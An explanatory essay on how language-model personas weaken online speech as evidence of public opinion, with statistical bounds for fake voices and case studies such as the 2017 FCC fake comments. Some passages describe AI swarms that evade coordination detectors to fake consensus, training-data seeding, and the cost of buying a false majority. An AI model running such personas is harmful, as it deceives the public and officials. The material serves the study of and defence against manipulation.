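# Language-model personas and online speech as evidence of public opinion

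## How online speech came to be read as evidence of what people value

Public opinion is what a population thinks about matters of common concern. Nobody can observe it directly, so governments, firms, journalists and researchers infer it from signs such as votes, polls, letters, demonstrations and, more recently, online posts, reviews, comments and forum threads. The legibility of public opinion is how well an observer can infer it from the available signs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cast doubt on online speech as a sign because they let one operator write as hundreds of apparently separate people. How much can observers still learn from online speech about what a population thinks and values?

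Evidence of what people value matters most when those values change slowly. A legislature or company that wants to notice such a shift needs evidence that does not come from parties with a stake in the result. An industry can commission a poll and choose the questions, and a ministry can claim public support. Online speech seemed to avoid this problem because millions of people produced it unprompted and for their own reasons.

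An AI persona is an online identity that is presented as a real person but whose words come from a language model, whether a human or software runs the account. AI-assisted speech, by contrast, is text that a model helped write but that states the view of the real person who posts it. A pseudonym alone does not make an account a persona. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) points out that an anonymous account misrepresents its owner only if it pretends to be somebody its owner is not.

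Some older terms describe what an operator can do with many such accounts. Astroturfing makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is when accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by Meta, the owner of Facebook, which makes fake accounts central. If the accounts make it falsely appear that many independent people agree, the result is synthetic consensus.

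Observers need to distinguish between attention, opinion and values. Suppose a company plans a wind farm near a town. The number of posts that mention the plan measures attention. Whether residents want the council to approve it is an opinion. The weight they give to an open landscape against cheap power is a value, which will also affect how they respond to a proposed road or housing estate. Software can count mentions in seconds, but identifying an opinion takes interpretation, and identifying a lasting value takes inference from many opinions over years. Most checks of posts against an outside standard, such as a poll or an election, concern attention and opinion, so claims about values require the most inference and have been tested the least.

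### Who reads online speech, and for what

Among people who read online speech as public opinion, researchers have described journalists most closely. *Watching the Democratic debate tonight* (McGregor, 2019) summarises McGregor's study of 385 news stories about the 2016 US presidential election that used social media to report public opinion, and her interviews with 18 of the journalists. Nearly three quarters of the stories used posts or platform statistics to say who was ahead or behind. Many of the journalists said they started with a theory for the story and then looked for posts to illustrate it. James Hohmann of the Washington Post told her that, the morning after a debate, he could use online mentions to say "definitively" that Bernie Sanders had won. Journalists found many of the posts in their own timelines, where they mostly follow other journalists. McGregor chose the stories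 because they used social media, so her figures show how reporters used it but not how often.

In *Social Media as Public Opinion*, McGregor treats public opinion as a representation that the available methods and data help to create. This is a stronger claim than saying that journalists sometimes choose bad samples. A candidate who "won the debate" on Twitter gets covered as a winner, and the coverage then shapes what people think of the candidate. For *Taking the Temperature of the Room*, McGregor also interviewed 13 professionals from the 2016 presidential campaigns about how they used social media to understand the public. Dubois, Gruzd and Jacobson (2020), in *Journalists’ Use of Social Media to Infer Public Opinion*, add that citizens are often unaware that their posts are used this way. Unlike a poll respondent, someone complaining about a train usually doesn't know that the comment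 will count as opinion, which is part of what made the complaint worth reading.

Firms began studying online speech early, reading customer reviews to learn what buyers dislike. By 2010, companies such as Nielsen Buzzmetrics were selling sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of text into favourable and unfavourable, as a measure of opinion. Researchers had by then matched blog posts to book sales and film takings. Governments are tempted mostly by the low price. In an interview on the blog of the journal Policy & Internet, the Oxford sociologist Grant Blank was asked about governments and media dropping expensive surveys for social media. He said some people were trying to make it work and called the ease and low cost "very seductive".

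### What happened when researchers checked

The academic case for using posts in place of polls owes much to *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010). The team collected a billion Twitter messages from 2008 and 2009 and kept those that contained a keyword such as "jobs" or "obama". A message counted as positive if it contained any of about 1,600 listed words, and as negative if it contained any of about 1,200 others. Each day's score was the number of positive messages divided by the number of negative ones, averaged over a window of days, often 15, to smooth out the jumps. This method misclassified many messages. For example, the list included the noun "will" as mildly positive, so thousands of messages that used the verb counted as positive. The team accepted such errors, reasoning that they cancel out over many messages, but noted that this fails if the errors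 are related to opinion.

With 15-day smoothing, the score for "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's daily index of economic confidence (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and the score for "obama" had a correlation of 0.725 with the president's approval rating in 2009. These correlations are respectable for such a crude method. But Obama's approval rating declined steadily over that year, and any two measures that fall steadily over the same period will correlate. The correlation with the 2008 election polls was −0.08, effectively zero. Replacing "jobs" with "job" cut the correlation with the Gallup index to 0.10, and the team could not work out why from reading the messages.

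Forecasts of the Gallup index a month ahead reached a correlation of 0.804 using the index's own past values, and adding tweets raised it to 0.810. Forecasts using tweets alone reached 0.775.

The same data show that frequent mentions of a candidate do not necessarily indicate support. The number of messages that mentioned "obama" correlated with his standing in the 2008 polls at 0.79. The number that mentioned "mccain", his opponent, also correlated with Obama's standing, at 0.74, so anyone who read those mentions as support for McCain would have mistaken Obama's gains for McCain's. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that mentions of both names reflected election news, most of which was good for Obama that year.

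Elections are a harder test than polls because each one ends in a count of votes. The claim that tweets could predict elections spread after a 2010 paper by Tumasjan and colleagues, who counted mentions of the German parties before the 2009 federal election and came within an average of 1.65 percentage points of the result. Jungherr and colleagues replied that the method had left out parties without seats in parliament. When they included every party, the method wrongly predicted a Pirate Party win, and the size of the error changed with the dates they chose.

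Daniel Gayo-Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, then reviewed the whole literature on predicting elections from Twitter. His paper *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter and all I got was this Lousy Paper* (2012) lists eight flaws in this research. Every paper he found explained, after the vote, how the result could have been predicted. Researchers had no agreed way of counting a "vote" on Twitter, sentiment-analysis tools were often barely better than chance, and nearly everybody ignored that only people who care about politics tweet about it. His own analysis of tweets about the 2008 US election had Obama winning every state.

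A companion paper, *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012), compares the results. It includes a replication by Metaxas and colleagues, who applied both standard methods, counting tweets and scoring sentiment, to six US races of 2010. Each method predicted the winner in three of the six. In Kentucky, counting tweets picked the right candidate but missed the vote shares by an average of 39.6 points, so even a correct prediction could be luck. Some results were better, and a count of tweets before the Dutch senate election of 2011 came close to the accuracy of polls. But nobody could say in advance which elections tweets would predict well, and researchers rarely published failures. Gayo-Avello concluded that posts might give some indication of an outcome, but that nothing so far showed they could replace polls. Cody, Reagan and colleagues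 (2016) observed that many studies never compared their Twitter results with actual polling data.

### Who posts

One problem is that the users of any one site are not representative of the population. *Representativeness of social media in Great Britain* (Blank and Lutz) compared the users of six platforms with a representative survey and found that none matched the general population. *The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research* (Blank, 2016) found that British Twitter users were younger, wealthier and better educated than other internet users, who differed from people offline in the same ways.

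Twitter users in Britain voted very differently from everyone else. Jon Mellon and Chris Prosser measured the difference with the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters, and Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* reports the figures for 2017. Twitter users voted Labour over Conservative by 54% to 27%, while everyone else voted Conservative by 45% to 39%. In the 2016 referendum on the European Union, Twitter users chose Remain by 68% to 32%, and everyone else chose Leave by 54% to 46%. Twitter users favoured the losing side both times. Demographics, especially age, explained the gap. Researchers who know the ages of a sample can reweight it, but people reading posts seldom know anybody's age.

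A small share of users also writes most posts. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American users wrote 80% of all tweets from American adults. Pew's later *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, which used a different cut-off, found that the most active quarter produced 97% of tweets over three months of 2021, while the median user in the other three quarters produced none in a month. The group is smaller still for political or social issues, which only 9% of U.S. social media users often post or share about, according to Pew's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*. This concentration does not by itself bias a reading of what people value, and the 2019 study found only modest differences in many attitudes between frequent and rare tweeters. But it makes the reading depend on a small group, which can change.

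*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) used data from the American National Election Studies, a survey based on a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In 2020, when Twitter users were weighted by how often they posted, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 56 percentage points. By 2024, when Twitter had become X, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points. The user base as a whole stayed slightly Democratic throughout, but the Democrats who still visited had largely stopped posting. The amount of posting fell by nearly half on both X and Facebook, and the people with the warmest feelings for their own party and the coldest for the other posted about politics most. The 73-point figure is approximate because it depends on respondents' own reports of how often they post and on Törnberg's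 conversion of those reports into numbers, but even half that swing would be much larger than most real changes in opinion.

### Whether it was ever good evidence

Some researchers would say that language models can do little to damage online speech as evidence of public opinion, because it was already weak evidence. *Why Social Media Data Don't Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, adds practical reasons to the statistical ones: researchers can see only public profiles, politicians and journalists are heavily overrepresented on Twitter, and some political parties delete comments. If the purpose is to estimate what share of a population holds a view, this position seems hard for critics and optimists alike to dispute.

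 The record of the election studies supports it, and so do the figures on who posts.

A more modest defence is that posts can show how public opinion is changing, even if they can't show what share of people hold each view. The British political writer Mark Pack argues in *Political views of Twitter users do not match the wider population* that the views of a skewed set of users can still move in step with everyone else's. That works as long as the skew stays constant. Törnberg's figures show it shifting by more than 70 points in four years on one site, so a trend in posts may reflect a change in who posts.

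The better reply is that online speech can reveal concerns pollsters didn't think to ask about. A poll collects answers only to the questions its writers chose, in the words they chose. Critics cited in *Mass Observing British Politics* also argue that polling promotes the concerns of the elite who write the questions. O'Connor and colleagues already saw an advantage in online speech because the range of possible questions was limited only by what people chose to talk about. If forty people on a forum for carers describe the same fault in a benefits form, an official learns that the fault exists and what carers call it. It hardly matters that the forty are unrepresentative, because nobody is using them to estimate a percentage.

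### Three assumptions

Treating online speech as evidence of public opinion requires three assumptions. The first is that each voice belongs to a person who holds the view expressed. The second is that the voices are independent, so that a thousand of them carry more information than one. The third is that people who speak online resemble those who do not, or differ from them in ways an observer can measure and correct for.

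Evidence from before language models mostly suggests that people who post online do not resemble the wider public. It was also doubtful that their posts were independent of one another. Among the most active American tweeters in Pew's 2021 data, 49% of posts were retweets and 33% were replies, so much of the volume came from people passing on or answering what others had said. Users also converge on a phrase or hashtag without planning to, which Di Marco and colleagues call organic synchronisation. Researchers mostly took for granted that posts came from real people, although campaigns had invented supporters long before language models, and Gayo-Avello was already telling his colleagues in 2012 to remove puppets and spammers from their data.

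AI personas violate both the assumption that each voice belongs to a real person and the assumption that voices are independent. An operator with 300 personas adds 300 voices but at most one person, and all 300 say what the operator wants. The size of the resulting error in a count depends on the contamination share, the fraction of voices in the sample that do not belong to the people they claim to be. These errors don't cancel out, because they all push the count in the same direction.

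Language-model personas undermine the methods used to correct for differences between people who post online and people who do not, though they do not change those differences themselves. To reweight a sample by age or region, a researcher needs to know each speaker's age and region, but a persona's profile contains whatever its operator typed. Surveys of users do not solve this. The British and American election studies can describe the real people who post, but personas never enter the survey. The mix of voices on a site may therefore differ from the mix of its human posters by an amount that such surveys cannot detect.

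AI-assisted speech does less damage because the person exists and holds the view, so a count of people stays accurate. But if a model suggests the same phrases to thousands of users, an observer loses some of the evidence about how people themselves describe a problem and may mistake their similar sentences for a coordinated campaign.

Discovery is the use of online speech that best survived the older criticism. It doesn't require posters to resemble the public or to be very independent of one another, but it does require real people, so at least one of those forty carers has to be real. An official who suspects that a complaint was invented can add a question to a probability-sample survey and find out how many people share it. A reporter looking for reactions on the morning after a debate has no time to do that.

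## What a count of voices can show when some of them are fake

Suppose a reporter counts 1,000 accounts that have posted about a proposed wind farm, 600 of them in favor. She suspects that some of the accounts are AI personas but can't tell which. She can still work out how wrong the count could be if she knows an upper limit on the number of fakes.

### A range in place of a percentage

Write P for the observed support, here 60%, and ε for the contamination share. Support among the real voices is p, and support among the fake ones is f. The observed figure is a weighted average of the two:

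P = (1 − ε)p + εf

The reporter wants p, which equals (P − εf)/(1 − ε). She doesn't know f, but as a share it must lie between 0 and 1. So p is (P − ε)/(1 − ε) if every fake supports the wind farm and P/(1 − ε) if every fake opposes it. Real support lies between these two values, with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1.

With 20% fakes, 200 of the 1,000 accounts are personas. If all 200 are in favour, then 400 of the 800 real people are too, which is 50%. If all 200 are against, then 600 of the 800 real people are in favour, which is 75%. So a count showing 60% support means that between 50% and 75% of the real people are in favour.

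Horowitz and Manski (1992) derived these limits in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, for any data set in which an unknown part of the entries is wrong. They later published the work as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995). They proved that every value inside the range fits the data, so the range cannot be narrowed without more information. They also showed that an observer needs only an upper limit on ε, not its exact value. Such upper limits are hard to come by for online speech, although some researchers have measured how much text on particular sites is machine-written.

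A majority among real voices is certain only if the lower limit is above one half, which requires ε < 2P − 1. Even a small share of fake voices can therefore make a narrow majority uncertain.

| Observed support | Majority certain only if fakes are below | Real support if 10% of voices are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 47% to 58% |
| 55% | 10% | 50% to 61% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% to 67% |
| 70% | 40% | 67% to 78% |
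| 80% | 60% | 78% to 89% |

For comparison, gross errors make up 1% to 10% of routine data, with no adversary involved, according to a standard work on robust statistics that Horowitz and Manski quote.

The range gets wider if the fakes take the place of real people. Suppose an operator files comments in the names of 200 actual residents, and a council wants to know what all 1,000 named residents think. The 800 genuine comments contain between 400 and 600 supporters, as before, and the 200 residents whose names the operator used could add anywhere from 0 to 200 more. Support among the 1,000 is then anywhere from P − ε to P + ε, or 40% to 80%. Horowitz and Manski call this corrupted sampling and the milder case contaminated sampling.

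Their example shows how wide such ranges can be even for careful official data. In its survey of 1989 incomes, the US Census Bureau had to fill in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. Its published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. Without assumptions about the households that didn't answer fully, the true share could be anywhere from 39.4% to 63.6%.

Some statistics are less sensitive to fakes than a percentage is. If 20% of the ratings on a review site are fake, the median of the genuine ratings lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of all the ratings. If both percentiles are four stars, the genuine median is four stars, whatever the fake ratings were.

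The worst case may be too pessimistic, because observers usually know something about f. Nobody pays for personas that oppose his own project. If the reporter assumes that the fakes favour the wind farm at least as much as real people do, then p can't be above P, and her range narrows from 50–75% to 50–60%. This assumption is reasonable in many disputes, but it fails if opponents of the wind farm run crude "supporters" to discredit the other side, and she can't tell from the count whether they did. Stronger assumptions give a narrower conclusion but make it less credible, a trade-off that Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Taking the 60% at face value also requires an assumption, either that there are no fakes or that they split exactly as the real people do.

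### What a false majority costs

From the operator's side, the same equation gives a price. Let N be the number of real voices, of which Np are in favour, and add k personas, all in favour. Observed support becomes (Np + k)/(N + k). Setting this equal to the target P and solving for k gives

k = N(P − p)/(1 − P)

If 40% of 1,000 real voices support a position, an operator needs 200 supportive personas to raise apparent support to 50%, 500 to reach 60%, 2,000 to reach 80%, and 5,000 to reach 90%. Each new persona moves the percentage less than the one before, so an operator on a budget would aim for a modest majority, which also looks more natural than near-unanimity.

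The number of personas needed to shift a count depends on how many real people speak, not on how many live in the country. A planning consultation that draws 60 genuine comments needs 30 personas to move support from 40% to 60%, whether the town has five thousand residents or five hundred thousand. Few users post about politics, and Törnberg found that posting has declined. Both facts help an operator. If the number of people posting falls in proportion to the decline in posting, the number of personas needed to outvote them falls by the same proportion.

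Rival operators can cancel each other out and leave the percentage correct, but an observer can't tell from the count that this has happened. Suppose that an opponent adds 750 personas against to the 1,000 real voices with 40% support and the 500 personas in favour. Observed support returns to exactly 40%. But more than half of the 2,250 voices are now fake, and an observer who knows only that share and the observed percentage can conclude only that real support is between 0% and 90%.

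### False trends

Mark Pack defended online speech by arguing that a skewed set of users can still show which way opinion is moving. Much the same can be true when some of the users are fake. The equation gives the error in the observed figure as P − p = ε(f − p). If the contamination share ε and the lean of the fakes f stay the same, the observed level is wrong, but a change in real opinion still shows up, slightly reduced in size.

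A count of voices can show a false trend when the share of fake voices changes. Suppose real support stays at 50% for a year while fakes in favour grow from 2% to 12% of all voices. Observed support rises from 51% to 56%, entirely because of the added fakes. A five-point rise in a year would be news in most policy disputes.

Fakes can hide a trend just as easily. If real support falls from 50% to 45%, an operator can keep observed support at 51% by increasing fake supporters from 2% of voices to about 11%. A platform can also create a false trend, even when the operator does nothing new. If it deletes a large network of fakes, ε falls overnight and support for whatever the network was promoting appears to collapse.

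The limits for a single date also apply to trends. If observed support rises from 51% to 56%, and an observer knows only that fakes never made up more than 12% of voices, real support could have been anywhere from 44% to 58% at first and from 50% to 64% later. These ranges overlap by eight points, so real support may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

### Voices that are not independent

So far every voice has counted as one, which overstates the evidence when voices depend on each other. The usual measure of dependence is the correlation r between two voices picked at random, which is 0 if knowing one person's view doesn't help guess another's and 1 if they always agree.

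Suppose each voice has variance v. The variance of the sum of n voices is n times v, plus a covariance of rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent voices has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

and this m is the effective number of voices. With r = 0 it is n, and with r = 1 it is 1. What surprises most people is how little correlation it takes. At r = 0.01, far too weak for anyone to notice by reading, 10,000 voices carry as much information as 99 independent ones. The usual margin of error goes from about 1 percentage point to about 10. Adding more voices barely helps, since m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 100.

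A single operator can produce that correlation with a tenth of the accounts. If 1,000 of the 10,000 voices are personas that always agree, then about 1% of all possible pairs consist of two such personas. Even if the other 9,000 people are perfectly independent, the average correlation is 0.01. (The calculation treats the operator's side as unknown to the observer. An observer who knows it can use the contamination formula instead.)

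Real people's posts were never independent either, so even before language models, the effective number of voices was well below the raw count. But observers could often see that dependence, because retweets are labeled and copied slogans are easy to spot.

### The argument about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make the best-known recent argument that AI will remove those visible signs in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science* by 22 researchers from computer science, psychology and other fields. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

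Their central worry for anyone trying to gauge public opinion is synthetic consensus, because crowds are wiser than experts only when their members judge independently. Detectors generally identify coordinated accounts by finding behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. If a swarm gives each persona its own slang, posting rhythm and reasons, r stays close to 1 for the opinion the operator cares about, but everything an observer could measure makes it look close to 0. The formula for the effective number of voices still holds, but the observer no longer knows what value of r to use.

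Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm could plant the same view in communities that normally disagree. Agreement across a political divide is usually strong evidence because the two sides are unlikely to be copying each other. Faked agreement would therefore mislead careful observers, who look for this kind of evidence, more than others.

The article separates documented trends from projections, and the documented evidence is fairly limited. It cites the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. It also cites fabricated news outlets, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models shifted firmly held beliefs. Finally, it describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles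 across hundreds of websites with few human visitors, apparently so that programs gathering text to train language models will collect them. Of these examples, only the 2016 campaign involved a crowd of invented people, and humans ran it.

The article projects that one operator could run thousands of personas that would evade existing detectors and might test millions of variations of a message and spread the best ones. It describes the ways swarms could harm democracy as "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. It also suggests that simulation may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave, which suggests that nobody has observed many of them.

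Still, the statistical part of the argument depends very little on the projection. A thousand accounts under one person's control reduce the effective number of voices whether or not they learn from feedback. It remains uncertain how many such accounts exist and how hard they are to detect. Researchers have used experiments to try to settle the separate question of whether these accounts also change what real people believe.

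Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass critics until some of them withdraw from public life, a harm the contamination formula would not measure. In the earlier example of 1,000 real voices with 40% support, if 333 of the 600 opponents fall silent, observed support rises to 60%, the same as after adding 500 personas. But every remaining voice is genuine, so ε is zero and an audit for fakes would find none. The error now comes from who speaks, because the harassed people have left the sample and joined the silent majority.

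### Why more data does not help

For errors of that kind, statisticians have an exact formula. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population is always a product of three terms:

error = d × √((1 − q)/q) × σ

Here q is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The correlation across the population between holding the opinion and being in the sample is d. It measures how strongly being in favour is associated with speaking up.

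The formula is an identity, so it holds for any data set without assumptions. To prove it, we score each person 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if not. The covariance between that score and the opinion equals q times the error. Their correlation, d, is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the score and the opinion, √(q(1 − q)) and σ, so d = q × error/(√(q(1 − q)) × σ). Solving for the error gives Meng's formula.

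If 100,000 of a country's ten million adults post about a tax, q is 1%. If opinion in the country is evenly split and d is 0.005, a correlation so small that most researchers would call it zero, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. That is about eight times the textbook margin of error for 100,000 responses, which is 0.3 points. A simple random sample of about 400 people would have been as accurate as the 100,000 posts.

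Meng reached the same figure of about 400 for a huge sample of self-reported votes for Donald Trump in 2016, equivalent to losing 99.98% of the sample. In data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large academic survey of American voters, he found that the larger a state's electorate, the further Trump's actual vote share tended to lie from the usual 95% confidence interval. This happens because, with d fixed, the error relative to that of a random sample grows in proportion to the square root of the population. The error is about 16 times as large as a random sample's in the country of ten million, and would be 50 times as large in a country of 100 million.

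Valerie Bradley, Meng and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 on large American surveys of Covid-19 vaccination. It was an unusually good test because the surveys could be checked against official vaccination records. The big surveys had overestimated uptake. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, discusses why such results look paradoxical. A sample of 99% of the population would be almost free of error even if the selection were somewhat biased, so it seems that getting closer to 99% should steadily help. But the error becomes negligible only when the sample includes nearly everyone. With the d of the example above, it is 2.5 points at 1% of the population and still 0.75 points at 10%. Hardly any online conversation includes even 10% of a population.

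Polls based on probability samples avoid most of this problem because pollsters choose whom to contact at random, regardless of enthusiasm, whereas people who post online select themselves. The random draw keeps d close to zero.

Meng's formula covers only real people, since personas were never part of the population. Fake voices add their own error to the one that comes from who posts. If support is 50% in the country and 52.5% among people who post, and 5% of voices are fakes in favour, the fakes add another 2.4 points and the observer measures 54.9%. Neither error shrinks as the number of posts grows.

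### Why speech that counts is worth faking

An operator decides whether to create fakes, and the decision depends on who is reading. All of these calculations leave that decision out and treat the fakes as given. Economists have studied gamed signals, mostly in credit scores and search rankings. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) notes that a borrower who spreads her spending over several cards raises her credit score without becoming any more likely to repay.

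A count that includes fake supporters can still be informative. If ten campaigns each add 100 fake supporters, a reader who knows this can subtract 100 from each count and recover the true figures. But if five campaigns add 200 and five add none, and the reader can't tell which are which, subtracting the average of 100 leaves all ten figures wrong. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) formalizes this distinction. Each agent in its model has a "natural action", which it would take if nobody were judging, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily it can exaggerate. Readers see only the final action. When the stakes rise or exaggeration gets easier, they learn more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

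A simple version appears in their follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019):

x = η + mβγ

For a campaign, x is the support a reader sees, η is real support, γ is the campaign's gaming ability, β is how strongly the reader's decisions respond to x, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate in general. Suppose that η and γ are unrelated and vary equally across campaigns, and that β is 1. Real support then accounts for 1/(1 + m²) of the variation in x, which is 80% at m = 0.5, 50% at m = 1, and 10% at m = 3.

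Language models presumably raise m, since they make each extra voice easier to produce. A reader can subtract gaming that is equal across campaigns, but giving every campaign the same tools doesn't make it equal. Shared tools might even out skill, but slides on the follow-up paper (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) also include willingness to cheat and the private gain from success in gaming ability. A residents' group that would never invent a supporter still differs from a developer with millions at stake, even if both have a chatbot. The gap between them may even widen, since the honest group still has to find its supporters one at a time.

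In the model, a reader does better by responding less to data that people can game than the data seem to justify. In an example from the follow-up paper, a reader who ignores gaming moves her decision by 1 point for each point in the data. Campaigns respond by exaggerating, and if she keeps re-estimating how much to move, she settles at 0.7. She would do better still at about 0.6, even though the data she then receives would justify 0.75. Responding less gives campaigns less reason to exaggerate, and the benefit of cleaner data outweighs the harm from underreacting slightly.

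A ministry could commit to such a rule by announcing how much weight it will give online comments. Newsrooms would find this harder. Frankel and Kartik observe that a bank that underuses credit data loses out to competitors that don't, and an outlet that holds back a story about a public backlash is in a similar position. They also stress that their model is stylised and makes a qualitative point, so the figures are illustrative. The logic reverses for a reader who wants to know about gaming ability itself. For example, a politician who wants to know how well organised a lobby is may learn a lot from a flood of identical comments.

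*Muddled Information* also shows that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to those who were already watching. Once a ministry starts counting the complaints on a carers' forum, for example, people with a stake in the benefits form have a reason to write some, which makes the forum less informative even for researchers who had used it for years.

Gans and Kominers argue in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that when a measure consists mostly of gaming, removing some of the gaming can increase the total, because users' trust in the measure rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls. This applies where a better score earns a proportionally bigger reward, but not where the score only ranks competitors for a fixed number of places. A platform that removed half its personas could therefore make the remaining count more persuasive to a minister,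 and so more worth faking. The same removal would not create that incentive in a contest for ten places on a list of top posts.

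## Fabricated opinion before language models: leaked archives and legal inquiries

An observer who sees only the posts can rarely tell how many are fake. In a few cases, investigators have been able to judge this much better because a legal inquiry or a leak gave them the records of the people behind the posts. Two large, well-documented cases are the comments sent to an American regulator in 2017 and the posts that Chinese officials wrote while posing as ordinary citizens in 2013 and 2014. Both happened before language models could write convincing comments.

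### Eighteen million fake comments

Net neutrality is the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet content equally, without blocking it, slowing it or charging more for some of it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

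Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General* that Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California filed more than 7.7 million comments against repeal. The Attorney General's office couldn't trace another 1.6 million comments against repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

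The student invented commenters by combining a website that generates fake names with a disposable email service, according to TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021). New Statesman (2021) blames the FCC's lax checks for letting the fake comments through.

The industry's campaign used the names of real people. It hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect consumers' contact details. Most of the comments were meant to come from people who saw an invitation to join the campaign beside an offer of a reward for their details. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* mentions discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products. But the firms copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed, and one firm used details from a data breach. One comment for repeal carried the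 name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in a second round of settlements (Insurance Journal, 2023). The office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so it found that they had not broken New York law. However, it said the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role.

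Internal documents also show that the campaign's organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive wrote that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side.

A law review article, *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that the alarm over such comments is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of what this kind of consultation is for. This is a fair legal point, since an agency is supposed to weigh arguments, and a thousand copies of an argument add nothing to it. But the industry paid about 49 cents per fake comment, which makes sense only if it expected somebody to cite the total.

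### Filtering by wording

Before the inquiry, researchers had little beyond the comments themselves. The data scientist Jeff Kao explained his method in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). He removed exact duplicates, which left 2,955,182 different texts. He then turned each into a list of numbers representing the average meaning of its words, and grouped texts with similar numbers. Fewer than 800,000 comments belonged to no group.

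The grouping exposed a disguised campaign of 1.3 million comments for repeal. Software had swapped synonyms into a fixed template, so almost every comment was unique and a search for identical text would have missed the campaign. Kao suspected several million more fakes on the same side. He also noticed suspicious campaigns against repeal, but none as large and as carefully disguised. The attorney general's office, which had access to records, later found that more than half of the fakes were against repeal.

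Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, treated Kao's 800,000 unique comments as the best record of what Americans had told the FCC, and reported that 99.7% of them opposed repeal. That percentage comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, all but three of which opposed repeal, according to Education Week (2018). Kao had reported the same result a year earlier. Singel also matched 646,041 of the comments to congressional districts and found strong support for net neutrality in both Republican and Democratic districts.

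The 99.7% describes people who cared enough to write their own comment, as Kao acknowledged, so it can't substitute for a poll. The filter also removed much genuine opinion, because many of the duplicates came from legitimate mailing campaigns, which supply a text for real people to send, as Fortune (2017) noted. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) argues that even a fill-in-the-blanks comment isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed their real name.

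The attorney general's figures imply that a little over 4 million comments were genuine. At most 800,000 of those were unique, so the filter wrongly flagged about 80% or more of the genuine comments (its false positive rate).

The same figures allow a rough check on Singel's result. Kao counted about 8.6 million comments for repeal. If all the others opposed it, observed opposition was about 61%. If we knew only that 81% of the comments were fake, real opposition could be anything from 0% to 100%, but the inquiry also established how many fakes were on each side. Subtracting 9.3 million fakes from the opponents and 8.5 million from the supporters leaves about 4.1 million real comments against repeal and 0.1 million for it, or roughly 98% opposed. This estimate is sensitive to small errors because 0.1 million is the difference between two large rounded numbers. But even if Kao had missed half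 a million comments for repeal, real opposition would be about 86%, so it seems safe to conclude that most genuine commenters opposed repeal.

Filtering comments for unique wording worked because original text took a person time to write. An operator who wanted a million comments had to copy one text or fill in a template, and both left a pattern. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) observed that investigators caught the fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. Researchers have since tried this on officials in experiments. With a language model, the operator can word every comment differently. Grouping comments by meaning then helps much less, because real people who oppose a policy also tend to make similar points.

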